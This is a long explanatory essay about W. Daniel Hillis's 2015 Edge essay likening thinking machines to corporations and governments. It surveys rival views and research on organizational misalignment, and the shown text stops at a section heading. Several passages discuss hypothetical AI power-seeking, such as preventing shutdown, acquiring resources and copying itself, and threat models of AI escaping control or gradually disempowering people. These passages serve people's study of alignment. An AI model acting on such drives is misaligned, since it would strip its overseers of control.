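# W. Daniel Hillis's "I Think, Therefore AI" (2015)

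## The essay and the other answers to Edge's 2015 question

*I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) is an essay of about 400 words that the American computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis wrote for Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes scientists, philosophers and artists. It is about thinking machines, AI systems able to reason and act for themselves. Hillis expects them to resemble the corporations and governments people have already built, which serve their makers imperfectly and pursue goals of their own. He concludes that people must design human values into the machines.

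### Edge's question and the book

Brockman began asking his contributors one question each January in 1998, according to Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking. The 2015 question, posted on Edge as *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), came with a prompt that opened with current fears about AI. Brockman cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "superintelligence", meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, and the astronomer Martin Rees on "Our Final Hour". He also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had just warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He then asked what kind of government an AI would choose for people and whether "their" society would be "our" society.

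Edge received 186 responses, some with several authors, totaling 131,500 words. Brockman collected them later that year in a book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, and The Marginalian (2015) listed Hillis among its contributors. The book is 541 pages long, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a digest from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

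### Hillis's background

Hillis had tried to build a thinking machine himself. In 1982, while a student at MIT, he cofounded the company Thinking Machines, whose motto was "building a machine that will be proud of us". Its computer, the Connection Machine, showed that parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, was practical. The company failed as a business and never produced an artificial intelligence. Hillis told the interviewer in MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006) that enough time to do so "would have been decades, maybe lifetimes", and science still had no real answer to what a mind is.

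In the same interview Hillis called the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky his mentor. He had lived in Minsky's basement while Minsky was writing *Society of Mind*, and read the book a page or two at a time. Hillis thought Minsky was wrong about most of the details but right to picture the mind as many loosely coupled, semiautonomous processes. In 2015 he used nearly the same word when he called governments, corporations and NGOs "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions". For someone who already sees a mind as a loose assembly of parts, comparing a thinking machine with an organization of people is fairly natural.

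### The claims in the essay

Hillis starts by claiming that intelligence by its nature grows, so machines that think will think for themselves, and they will be "ambitious, hungry for power—both physical and computational". Physical and computational power most naturally mean energy and processing capacity, so Hillis has not claimed that the machines will want to rule anyone. His claim is still a large one, and he offers no reason for it beyond the words "like us" and an unexplained remark about "the shadows of evolution".

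Hillis also asserts that thinking machines will be smarter than people, and that the machines they make will be smarter still, but he gives no mechanism or date. Another contributor, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, lists what such a process would require in a passage that MIRI excerpts. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover new structures that simplify hard reasoning, and design new computing mechanisms and algorithms. It would then have to give those mechanisms the autonomy and resources to repeat the cycle. Dietterich sees danger only in granting autonomy and resources, and thinks engineers could limit it as they routinely do when testing new devices. Hillis takes the whole sequence for granted and calls it "the most important design problem in all of time".

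Hillis begins his argument with organizations, which he treats as earlier attempts to build ambitious, partly independent things. People designed governments and corporations to serve the common good, but people are imperfect designers, and the organizations developed "goals of their own". Over time, Hillis writes, an organization's goals are "never exactly aligned with the intentions of the designers". Alignment, in this sense, is how closely a system's goals match its designers' intentions. An emergent goal, a phrase Hillis adopted in 2019, is one that a system comes to pursue but that nobody designed into it.

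As evidence, Hillis offers a few examples that he expects readers to recognize. He writes that no intelligent chief executive believes that the corporation efficiently serves its shareholders, that governments do not work relentlessly for their citizens, and that democracies serve corporations better than they serve individuals. Yet without organizations, he argues, people could not build a computer or feed a population of seven billion, and they have come to depend on organizations they can no longer fully understand or control. Hillis gives no figures and names no firm. His argument also needs to distinguish a corporation that has acquired a goal of its own from one that is simply bad at the goal it was given, but his examples do not, since either could serve its shareholders inefficiently.

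Hillis then writes, "Thinking machines are going to be like that, only more so." The essay gives some support for the likeness, since the cause he names, imperfect design, would apply to anything people design. It gives much less support for "more so," which seems to depend on the machines' superior intelligence and hunger for power, both of which he asserted at the start.

Hillis does not predict human extinction, and he uses the word "extinction" only once, to convey how daunting the world's environmental, social and economic problems already are. He is certain that thinking machines will be powerful enough to hurt people and that they will not always act in people's best interests. He leaves open whether they can help humanity "find our way" in the long run, and where humanity will end up on "the panacea/apocalypse continuum". Long Now took him to mean that well-designed machines may still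 mostly do what their designers intended.

Hillis ends the essay by saying that thinking machines will outlive people, as children outlive their parents, and that they also need to surpass people, which "requires designing into them the values that make us human". He does not say whose values these are or how anyone would instil them. He calls the problem hard, but does not explain why designers who have never kept an organization aligned would succeed with something smarter.

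Other contributors discussed those gaps in more detail, as the excerpts in MIRI's digest show. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that AI researchers treat a machine's goal as given from outside, and called for research into machines that learn the broad system of human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued that preferences contain information that beliefs do not. For any mind appalled by the idea of turning all available matter into paperclips, he argued, one can describe a slightly different mind that prefers it, so greater intelligence will not supply the right values by itself. Dirk Helbing doubted that people should choose the values at all. He wrote that machines acting on human principles of self-regard could not overcome crime or war, and that it might be better to let them evolve a superior ethics of their own.

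### Answers that deny a drive for power

Contributors did not see one another's responses before submitting, so Hillis and the others were not replying to one another, even where their answers contradict each other. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro mentioned this in *Edge Essay* (2015), when he posted his own response.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) rejects the premise that thinking machines would be ambitious. He describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human despots want to dominate, he argues, because natural selection shaped certain circuits in one species of primate. Expecting the same of a machine projects "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. The evolutionary biologist Mark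 Pagel argues similarly in his Edge answer that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that a computer does not mind being switched off.

Pinker's objection is a good one against Hillis's "like us", but it is weaker against his comparison with organizations. A corporation has no hormones and no evolutionary past of the kind Pinker describes, yet Hillis says it pursues goals that its founders never chose. Pinker could reply that a corporation is made up of people with evolved ambitions, so a machine with no people inside it might not depart from its makers' goals in the same way.

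Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, supplies the argument for power-seeking that Hillis left out. He starts from Pinker's premise that a rational system's goals are "completely separable" from its reasoning. But almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that prevents others from turning it off, acquires more computing power and money, and makes copies of itself. Omohundro calls these subgoals "rational drives". A system needs no lust for power to pursue them, only a goal and enough competence to see what would help. He expects systems to pursue them in harmful ways unless designers build in human ethical values, though he also thinks people can keep even very powerful systems under control, because such systems must obey the laws of physics and mathematics. So even if Pinker is right that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, he may be wrong that it brings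 no tendency to accumulate power. The same objection applies to Pagel's indifferent computer, which could have a reason to prevent being switched off without fearing it.

Pinker also argues that engineers will build in safeguards, with the same common sense that they apply to table saws and space heaters. They will have time to do it, because human-level AI is "still the standard 15-to-25 years away" and progress is "hype-defyingly slow", leaving people "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He compares the fear of runaway computers to the Y2K bug. The argument about safeguards relies heavily on slow progress, and AI has advanced much faster since 2015 than Pinker supposed. In an article that ArtsJournal excerpted as *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he adds a point that does not depend on timing. A system that pursued one goal and ignored every other would be "artificially stupid",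 and no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power. This answers the worry about a paperclip maximizer, but not the gradual, partial misalignment that Hillis describes in organizations that sophisticated societies did build and empower.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach agrees with Pinker about intelligence but is much more worried about the consequences. In *The Age Of The New Machines*, Bach (2015) writes that intelligence is a toolbox for reaching a given goal, and that the human desire for power comes from primate evolution. The motives of artificial minds will "at least initially" be those of the organizations and people who use them. Bach argues that once general intelligence is feasible, every large corporation and government will have to adopt it to survive. A company whose business model is not benevolent could then become "truly dangerous", while a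 benevolent one could do more good. Hillis worries that machines will stop serving their makers' purposes, but Bach may be more concerned about how well they serve them. He thinks existing institutions are badly designed, and regards building benevolent AI as closely tied to reforming them.

### Answers that deny such machines are in sight

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) argues in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that people cannot infer wider competence from a machine's performance on a task, as they reasonably can with a person. Chess programs beat every human player, but they cannot explain why one type of move is good and do not know that they are playing a game. An image-labelling system of 2014 could correctly label a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy, but it might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts,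 and it could not show a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. Brooks therefore considers fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded", and likens them to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives will soon follow.

In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, the engineer Bart Kosko (2015) writes that machines do not think. They turn inputs into outputs, and two of the most popular ways of learning to do so date from the 1960s and 1970s. One, k-means clustering, sorts unlabelled data into groups. The other, backpropagation, adjusts a neural network step by step until its outputs match examples supplied by a teacher. Kosko identifies both as special cases of a standard statistical procedure for climbing a "hill of probability" to the nearest peak. He attributes recent progress to faster chips and writes that vast numbers of additions and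 multiplications are "not likely to suddenly wake up one day and take over the world".

Backpropagation still trains today's models, so Kosko was right about the algorithm. But those models can do far more than sort pictures, and a method's age turned out to be a poor guide to what it could achieve. Even without that progress, his argument had a gap, because we can't infer how a whole system will behave from the fact that each step is arithmetic.

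Some AI developers shared the sceptics' doubts about timing. In *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, the historian of ideas Arikha (2015) did not believe that anyone could replicate an embodied, emotional being, and expected machines to keep evolving according to human needs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, wrote in the same collection that human-level AI was not imminent. They thought it would take a generation of talented researchers, and welcomed the time this would leave for questions of safety and ethics.

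Brooks has kept a public record of his forecasts since 2018. In 2025 he made a new set of ten-year predictions on subjects including humanoid robots and large language models, and added them to his annual review in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. In January 2026 the columnist Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quoted his view that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog is "so much harder than most people imagine". That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks kept 2048 as the earliest date for the doglike robot. He forecast that no robot would understand its own existence, or the existence of humans, the way a six-year-old understands humans before 2050.

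He does not discuss AI takeover in that post, and his milestones measure something different from what concerned Hillis. Several involve robots moving about in cluttered homes or caring for the elderly. If Hillis is right that corporations drift from their designers' intentions, a system can do so without being able to climb stairs or having a childlike grasp of its own existence.

### Machine-run corporations as good news

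The physicist Antony Garrett Lisi shared Hillis's starting point but drew a much more optimistic conclusion from half of it. He wrote Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, according to the contents list of the book's German edition, *Was sollen wir von Künstlicher Intelligenz halten?* (Brockman, 2017). Lisi observes that society already contains nonhuman autonomous entities with legal rights, namely corporations, which he calls "sociopaths" that have done great damage and also a great deal of good.

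Lisi expects company boards to delegate more and more decisions to computers, until "the corporate boards of the future will be circuit boards". Superintelligent machines will be expensive to run at first, so they will have to earn money by selling things people want, under the rules of the existing economy. He thinks they will do this better than human managers, and that the result would be much like the present world, with cheaper goods and more leisure.

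Lisi's optimism is more limited than his title suggests. He writes that machines will be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while", but does not say what happens afterwards. He also thinks that governments will probably operate the first superintelligent machines, which he considers "much more hazardous" because governments make their own laws and have resorted to torture and war when they felt threatened. His machine-run corporations therefore stay useful because they face competition and a legal system they do not control. Hillis doubts that the legal system is beyond the control of even ordinary corporations, which he thinks democracies serve better than they serve individuals.

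### How the answers divide

Reviewers disagreed about how pessimistic the collection was. In reviews that Edge gathered, one reviewer found equal numbers of pessimistic and optimistic assessments, while another thought that few contributors were as pessimistic as Hawking. For 公文 and 羽木 (2016), *AIをどう見るか* ("How to View AI"), Shumpei Kumon and a colleague at the Japanese research institute NIRA worked with a team that read the essays of all 192 contributors and classified each on four scales. The team agreed on the labels in meetings and did not check them with the essayists. It counted contributors twice if they worked in two fields, which gave 219 entries.

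| View of AI's effect on society | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | 35% |
| Neutral | 24% |
| Pessimistic | 13% |
| Other, including no stated view | about 28% |

Contributors were almost evenly split on what to do about AI, with 34% for pressing ahead and 31% for caution. Their opinions also varied with the kind of AI they had in mind. Of those who pictured narrow tools, 42% were optimistic. Those who pictured AI beyond the human level, as Hillis did, were most often neutral, and 44% of them urged caution. Much of the optimism in the collection was therefore about less capable machines than the ones Hillis discussed.

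The labels are coarse, and Kumon's team classed Omohundro as an optimist who would press ahead even though he had warned about systems that resist being turned off. Even a perfect count would describe only the people Brockman invited. The psychologist Alison Gopnik disclosed in one of the articles on Edge that Brockman was her literary agent, and another contributor, Sheizaf Rafaeli, wrote that many of the respondents were his close friends. AI specialists wrote only 23 of the 219 entries. They and the technology executives were more positive than the rest, perhaps because of what they knew or what they stood to gain.

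A collection like this can show which arguments informed people found convincing in January 2015, but not what share of experts held a view. The contributors wrote without seeing one another's work, so an argument that recurs is one that several of them chose independently. 公文 and 羽木 advised against settling the matter by majority because AI's effects on humanity could be large and irreversible.

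## The argument that AI will behave like corporations and governments

### An argument from likeness

Hillis compares machines with organizations over two paragraphs of his 2015 essay. His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People designed corporations and governments to serve them.
2. Because people are imperfect designers, those organizations developed goals of their own.
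3. The organizations still serve people, but imperfectly, and nobody can fully understand or control them.
4. Thinking machines resemble these organizations, since the same imperfect designers will build them to serve people, and they will be ambitious and partly autonomous.
5. Therefore thinking machines will also develop goals of their own and serve people imperfectly, to an even greater degree.

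This argument by analogy infers that two things which share some features also share another. The inference works only if the shared features are relevant to the inferred one. A whale is shaped roughly like a shark, but that is no reason to expect it to have gills, because that shape does not give an animal gills. In Hillis's argument, the shared feature is imperfect design. If imperfect design is enough to produce stray goals in anything complicated, premise 2 already covers machines, and organizations are the evidence for a general rule. If organizations develop stray goals for a reason specific to them, such as managers looking after their own careers, machines would need a corresponding cause, and Hillis does not name one.

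The analogy may support the claim that machines will behave as organizations do, but it can't support the last part of the conclusion, that they will do so "more so". That needs either a trend, such as evidence that organizations drift further as they grow more capable, or a relevant difference between organizations and machines. Much of the later debate has been about such differences.

### Organizations as hybrid intelligences

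In *Emergences*, a talk to scientists and writers at Edge, Hillis (2019) made the comparison much more literal. He said that corporations and nation states already are artificial intelligences, though probably not conscious ones. He called them hybrids, meaning that people and information technology work together in them as one intelligent system. These hybrids are much more powerful than individuals in some ways and much weaker in others. He described the AI that companies were then deploying as "the artificial nervous systems" of these hybrids. On this view, a runaway AI would be part of a corporation rather than a separate creature that resembles one.

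Hillis gave examples of how technology changes organizations. An employee could once ignore a company policy that was unkind or made no sense. Now the policy is often built into the software, and the employee cannot solve a customer's problem even if they want to. Corporations can also follow the details of bills going through Congress in a way that no individual can, so governments respond to them more than to people. The money corporations gather pays for better technology, which helps them gather more.

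His example of an emergent goal is less convincing. He said that nobody at Facebook decided to encourage conspiracy theory groups, but that the groups grew out of its business model. That makes them an unintended effect, which is not necessarily a goal. Hillis offered a usable test in his chapter in Brockman's *Possible Minds*, also published in 2019. He counted whatever directs an organization's actions as its goals, even if those goals are complicated and contradict one another. By that test, Facebook had the goal of holding people's attention, and the conspiracy groups were a by-product.

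The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who was in the audience, suggested how such goals might change with size. He said that a small restaurant tries to survive and make money for its owners, while a huge chain also tries to influence restaurant regulation and uses advertising to influence its customers. If he is right, this is the kind of trend that "more so" requires, but he offered it as an observation and gave no data.

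### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Hillis said there was "a very fundamental reason" why founders, shareholders, employees and customers do not control a corporation. He meant the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In Hillis's version of the law, a controller must have as many states as the thing it controls.

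Ashby's own version is narrower. A disturbance hits a system, a regulator chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. "Variety" is the number of distinct possibilities, so a regulator with three possible responses has a variety of three. *Ashby Ch 11*, an online summary of the chapter in which Ashby derived the law, sets the situation out as a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. The derivation needs one condition, that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes. Then:

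number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances and the regulator has 3 responses. Under the condition, one response never gives the same outcome for two disturbances, so disturbances that lead to the same outcome must each get a different response. At most three disturbances can therefore lead to any one outcome, and the 12 disturbances must produce at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need 12 responses.

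People often write the law in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In the example, log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, or four outcomes again. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, the cyberneticians Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn also subtract a term for buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without the regulator's help. Thick walls buffer a house by keeping out many changes in the weather before the thermostat has to act. One bit of buffering would reduce the four outcomes to two.

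Heylighen and Joslyn warn that a popular, stronger version of the law, which says that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general" because it leaves out buffering. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

Hillis's version is close to the one they reject, and in one way it is stronger, because he counts all the states of the thing being controlled, not only the disturbances that need a response. A driver has far fewer states available than a car engine has, but can still keep the car on the road.

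### Whether the law puts organizations beyond control

Hillis concluded that individuals "by definition" cannot control superintelligences of this kind. The law supports that only if control means fixing exactly what the organization does. Most people who want to control a corporation want less than that, such as for it to stay solvent and operate legally, and many different outcomes would satisfy them.

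With the earlier figure of 12 disturbances, the law requires only three responses if an owner is content with any of four outcomes, and only two if six outcomes are acceptable. Having enough responses does not guarantee success, because they might be the wrong ones. But Hillis's argument depends on the law ruling success out, and in these cases the law does not do so.

An individual can also gain variety from other people. A chief executive has managers, and a government has inspectors, courts and tax officials, who together can respond to far more situations than one person could. These helpers may have aims of their own, so part of the problem becomes controlling them. Hillis's conclusion is also about individuals, so it does not follow that a whole society cannot control its corporations. He seems to have agreed, at least for part of the discussion. He asked why people did not work out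 how to control corporations before worrying about hypothetical machines, and thought it "ought to be an easier job". Later in the discussion, he said that the chance to tax corporations had passed and that there was no turning back the clock.

Being hard to control also doesn't imply having goals. The weather has far more variety than any person, and nobody controls it, but it has no goals. Ashby's law might explain why people fail to correct an organization that has gone astray, but not why it went astray in one direction rather than another.

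Ashby's law may support Hillis's argument better if the corporation is treated as the regulator. He remarked that organizations often treat the influence of shareholders and others as a source of noise. A large company has lawyers, lobbyists and public relations staff, so it can respond in many ways to a shareholder's complaint or a new rule, while the shareholder has few possible responses. In Ashby's terms, the company may have enough variety to cancel the disturbance and carry on as before. Hillis did not develop the point this way, but it fits his examples better than the claim that control is impossible by definition.

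### Corporations are limited by the people in them

One objection to the comparison is that it understates how powerful AI could be. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a corporation far exceeds any one person at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner, but does much less well at work that depends on a single line of thought. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have hired the best player it could find for the board game Go, but it would not have played much better than that person. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of opponents in a game.

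Arbital places business strategy closer to Go than to airliner design. Corporations often have worse strategies than their cleverest employees, and they cannot rewrite the mental processes of their staff. An AI could improve its own algorithms, run much faster than a human brain, and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, makes a similar argument with a toy model of a team whose members each propose an idea and keep the best one. If the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, the best of 10 independent ideas averages about 131, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Miles says even this overstates how well a team would do, because colleagues tend to think alike and somebody has to recognize the best idea.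 When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its strongest moves looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and a committee of human players would probably have rejected it.

Miles also distinguishes how much work a system completes from how quickly it reacts. Corporations complete a lot of work but react slowly, which is partly why governments can keep up with them. Software could complete more work than humans and also react faster.

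The people inside a corporation also limit how badly it behaves. According to the Arbital article, tobacco companies have done great harm, but the people in them would still refuse to destroy the world for the company's sake. Managers who commit a crime for the company risk prison and disgrace, while most of the profit would go to others. Every corporation faces rivals, governments and a public at least as intelligent as it is. An AI with a strong lead might face none of these restraints.

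These objections work well against anyone who says that AI will be no more dangerous than a corporation. Hillis did not say that in 2015. He expected machines to be smarter and more powerful than organizations, so in a way Yudkowsky and Miles are spelling out what he meant by "more so". The objections are a stronger challenge to his 2019 advice to deal with corporations first. The article calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligent machines are harmless or very unlikely. Hillis would presumably answer that the machines work for the corporations, so controlling the corporations would also control the machines. That answer covers an AI that serves its owner too well, but not one that acts against its owner.

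Both objections also concern corporations in which people do the thinking. To keep things simple, Miles explicitly sets aside the fact that corporations use AI, but Hillis's hybrids are corporations that use AI. As AI takes over more of an organization's decisions, the slowness of human staff limits it less, and fewer people are in a position to refuse an order. Future corporations may therefore partly escape the limits that the objections describe in past ones.

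### Whether the comparison proves too much

In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace uses corporations to question the argument that AI will lead to catastrophe. The standard argument is that superhuman systems will pursue goals, that these goals will probably be bad for people, and that the future will therefore go very badly. Grace substitutes corporations for AI, and most of the steps still seem to hold. Corporations pursue goals that differ somewhat from what people want, and they can do things no individual can. Yet few people think corporations are about to end human life, so the argument must either be wrong or lack a premise that applies to AI but not to corporations.

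The differences Yudkowsky lists between AI and corporations could supply the missing premise. But relying on them gives up most of the support that the example of corporations provided, because the danger now comes from how AI differs from corporations. Claims about speed and self-improvement need separate evidence, and the history of corporations provides little.

Grace's objection weakens Hillis's conclusion less, because he concludes only that machines will serve people imperfectly and sometimes hurt them. Corporations already do both. But the similarity between machines and corporations doesn't support a much worse prediction.

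### Whether people did better as organizations grew

After Hillis's 2019 talk, Alison Gopnik accepted much of his account. She said that David Runciman had made the same argument about corporations and nation states, and had traced them to industrialization. Runciman later developed the idea in a book, *The Handover: How We Gave Control of our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs* (2023).

Gopnik objected that people became healthier and safer as these organizations grew. Some lost out, such as those who had grazed sheep on common land, but on average individuals got better at achieving their own goals. She saw no principle requiring the goals of corporations to be misaligned with those of individuals.

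Hillis replied that the outcome depends on a balance of power, which technology was tipping toward large corporations. Technology had done more to help them coordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence them. He said Google can check that everyone follows its policies, which the East India Company could not do. Gopnik answered that the potter Josiah Wedgwood had built factories in the eighteenth century for much the same purpose, and asked why the present should be a turning point. Hillis said it could be one, but he was not sure. He explained that by "now" he meant a long transition that included railways and the telegraph.

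That reply weakens his case, because if the transition began with the telegraph, the improvements in health that Gopnik cited happened during it. The physicist Seth Lloyd partly supported Hillis, saying that life expectancy, nutrition and height fell in England between 1730 and 1850, as people left the countryside for long hours in factories. Historians still argue about living standards in that period, and neither speaker cited figures. But Lloyd's point would matter even if only part of it is right, since an improvement over two centuries can include several bad decades.

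Hillis ended up fairly close to Gopnik's view. He compared people in large organizations to cells in a body, which gave up the ability to reproduce on their own but are generally better off, and called himself optimistic "in that sense". They still differed on whether technology would change how organizations and people had got along so far.

### Reasons to expect "more so"

The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths offered one reason in the same discussion. Technology companies often say that they are doing what businesses have always done, only better, and Griffiths replied that doing it better can be the problem. An organization with a slightly wrong objective does limited harm while it pursues that objective clumsily, but the side effects appear in full once it becomes good at it. He compared the clumsiness to regularization, a machine learning technique that keeps a system from fitting its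 objective too closely. His example was Facebook's system for choosing what users see, which earns money by capturing attention and uses the money to get better at capturing it.

This gives a mechanism for "more so". It requires only that machines be better than people at pursuing a badly specified goal, not that they want power. Gopnik thought the worry about attention was exaggerated, because people adapt. Someone who has just learned to read might find a street full of billboards exhausting, while practised readers take in the words without effort.

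In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues give a broader reason. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. People can vote or take their money elsewhere, but they have some influence even when they do neither, because institutions couldn't work without them. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, institutions need people less, and that influence weakens. These changes can reinforce one another, since companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to shape laws and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their future this way, without any AI seizing power.

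Their argument explains how Gopnik could be right about the past but wrong about the future. People prospered as organizations grew, but organizations needed people then. The argument also answers part of Grace's challenge, because it relies on a premise that applies to a world with advanced AI but did not apply to past corporations.

The argument assumes that AI will replace people across most of the economy, and that institutions behave well in large part because they need people economically. States also support pensioners and others who do no paid work, but many of those people can vote, and most governments still depend on taxing somebody. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxpayers, and some of them treat their citizens well while others don't.

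The economist Glen Weyl shares Hillis's starting point but sees the danger in keeping people and machines apart. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he says that superintelligence already exists in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. He argues that when designers separate digital systems from people, the systems become less useful, and also dangerous because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. If Weyl and Kulveit's team are both right, it matters a good deal whether organizations use AI to work with people or to replace them.

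### Hillis's view in 2024

Hillis described AI quite differently in a December 2024 podcast interview with Ferriss, *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)*. He said that current systems are not really artificial intelligence but "human intelligence on an artificial substrate", because they learn from what people have written and done. He related this to "The Songs of Eden", an old story of his about apes who repeat one another's grunts. The catchiest grunts survive and slowly turn into ideas, while the apes become better at holding them. In the story, human intelligence is a partnership between the apes and the ideas. Hillis had predicted that people might one day make machines intelligent by infecting them with human culture.

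Hillis thought AI was still mostly imitating, as children do at first, but was beginning to go beyond imitation. He also said that this was only one possible form of AI.

The new description affects the 2015 argument, though Hillis did not discuss this with Ferriss. A machine that learns from human writing might well become ambitious "like us", since the writing is full of ambitious people. Pinker's objection that ambition comes from evolution would then not apply, because the machine could copy what evolution produced. The machine might also learn human scruples from the writing, including the reluctance to do terrible things, which Yudkowsky finds in tobacco company employees.

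Hillis also told Ferriss that people used to understand the technology they designed, but that systems such as ChatGPT are partly designed, partly evolved and partly learned, and nobody can really say how they reach an answer. In 2015 he had blamed imperfect designers for the unintended goals of organizations. If nobody designs much of an AI system in detail, its goals may depend more on what it learned than on its designers' mistakes.

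Asked to rank his worries, Hillis did not deny that AI is "an existential risk for humans as we know them", and added that what is good about humans might continue in AIs. But he thought AI was more likely to help people deal with climate change and epidemics and avoid nuclear war. In 2015 he had left open which way things would go. He gave general reasons for his optimism, that the world has improved greatly over his lifetime and that people find it easier to imagine problems than solutions. In 2019, Gopnik had raised much the same record of improvement with him as an objection.

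## Studies of whether corporations and governments keep to their purpose

Hillis cites no research for his claims that companies do not efficiently serve their shareholders, that democracies serve corporations better than individuals, and that organizations drift from their designers' intentions. Social scientists have gathered evidence on all three claims, though rarely in quite the form he needs.

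### Executives who give up value to meet a forecast

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked finance executives what they would do to report good earnings. In 2003 they emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of a professional organization and handed out a paper version at a conference in New York. About one in ten responded. The respondents came from 401 firms, and most were chief financial officers. The researchers also interviewed 20 senior executives.

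Of those who answered, 78% would give up some economic value for smoother earnings, though some would make only a small sacrifice. To hit a quarterly earnings target, 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% would delay a new project, even if doing so lost a little value.

One question came close to an experiment. Executives considered a company whose capital costs 12% a year and a project that would return 16% at the same risk, so accepting it should make shareholders richer. The project would also reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. It was worth the same to shareholders whether or not the company met analysts' forecasts, but executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average when the company would still meet them and 59% when the project would make it miss by 10 cents.

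More than three-quarters of the executives said that managers want to hit targets partly for the sake of their outside reputation, while only 40% mentioned employee bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one told the interviewers. But most thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors punish a company severely for missing a forecast. If they are right, the shareholders are partly responsible, because their own behavior pushes the company to neglect their long-term interests.

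The stock market may not be the whole explanation. The sample included 46 private firms, and 59% of their executives would delay a project to hit a target, about the same as in public companies. They were much more likely than public-company executives to worry about breaking the terms of their loans. The group is small, but its answers give little reason to think that changing ownership alone would solve the problem.

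The survey supports Hillis's remark about chief executives fairly well, since "efficiently" is a demanding standard and these executives admitted falling short of it. However, most of them were not chief executives, and they described what they would do rather than what they had done. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) asserts that companies chasing targets destroy more value than the famous accounting frauds did. The survey shows that the practice is common, but it cannot establish that claim because the researchers did not measure how much money was at stake.

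### Whether democracies serve corporations better than individuals

A few months before Hillis's essay appeared, the political scientists Gilens and Page published *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which seemed to support his remark about democracies. They took 1,779 national poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they called affluent. They also recorded the positions of a set of powerful interest groups and industries.

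Taken alone, the views of average citizens predicted policy, but their influence almost disappeared when Gilens and Page put all three sets of views into one statistical model.

| Whose view changes, with the others held neutral | Chance of adoption when they oppose the change | Chance when they favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
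| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

None of these rows covers corporations alone. The affluent are individuals, and their views had almost no correlation with those of business groups, so evidence that the affluent get their way doesn't show that corporations do. Gilens and Page suggest that the views differ because wealthy people tend to want less government spending, while industries lobby for more of it in their own areas, such as weapons or farm subsidies.

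Gilens and Page came closer to Hillis's claim when they separated business groups from mass-membership groups such as labor unions. Business groups as a whole had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each issue. Individual groups of the two kinds were about equally influential. The business category also included professional associations, and the study recorded the positions of whole industries, not individual companies.

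The choice of policies could bias the result in either direction. Pollsters ask about prominent issues, so the data contain few of the narrow tax breaks and subsidies where one or two companies may have the most influence. But business groups often oppose change, and the US system blocks most changes. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. A company that opposes a change will therefore often get the outcome it wants without having influenced anyone.

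### The dispute over average and affluent citizens

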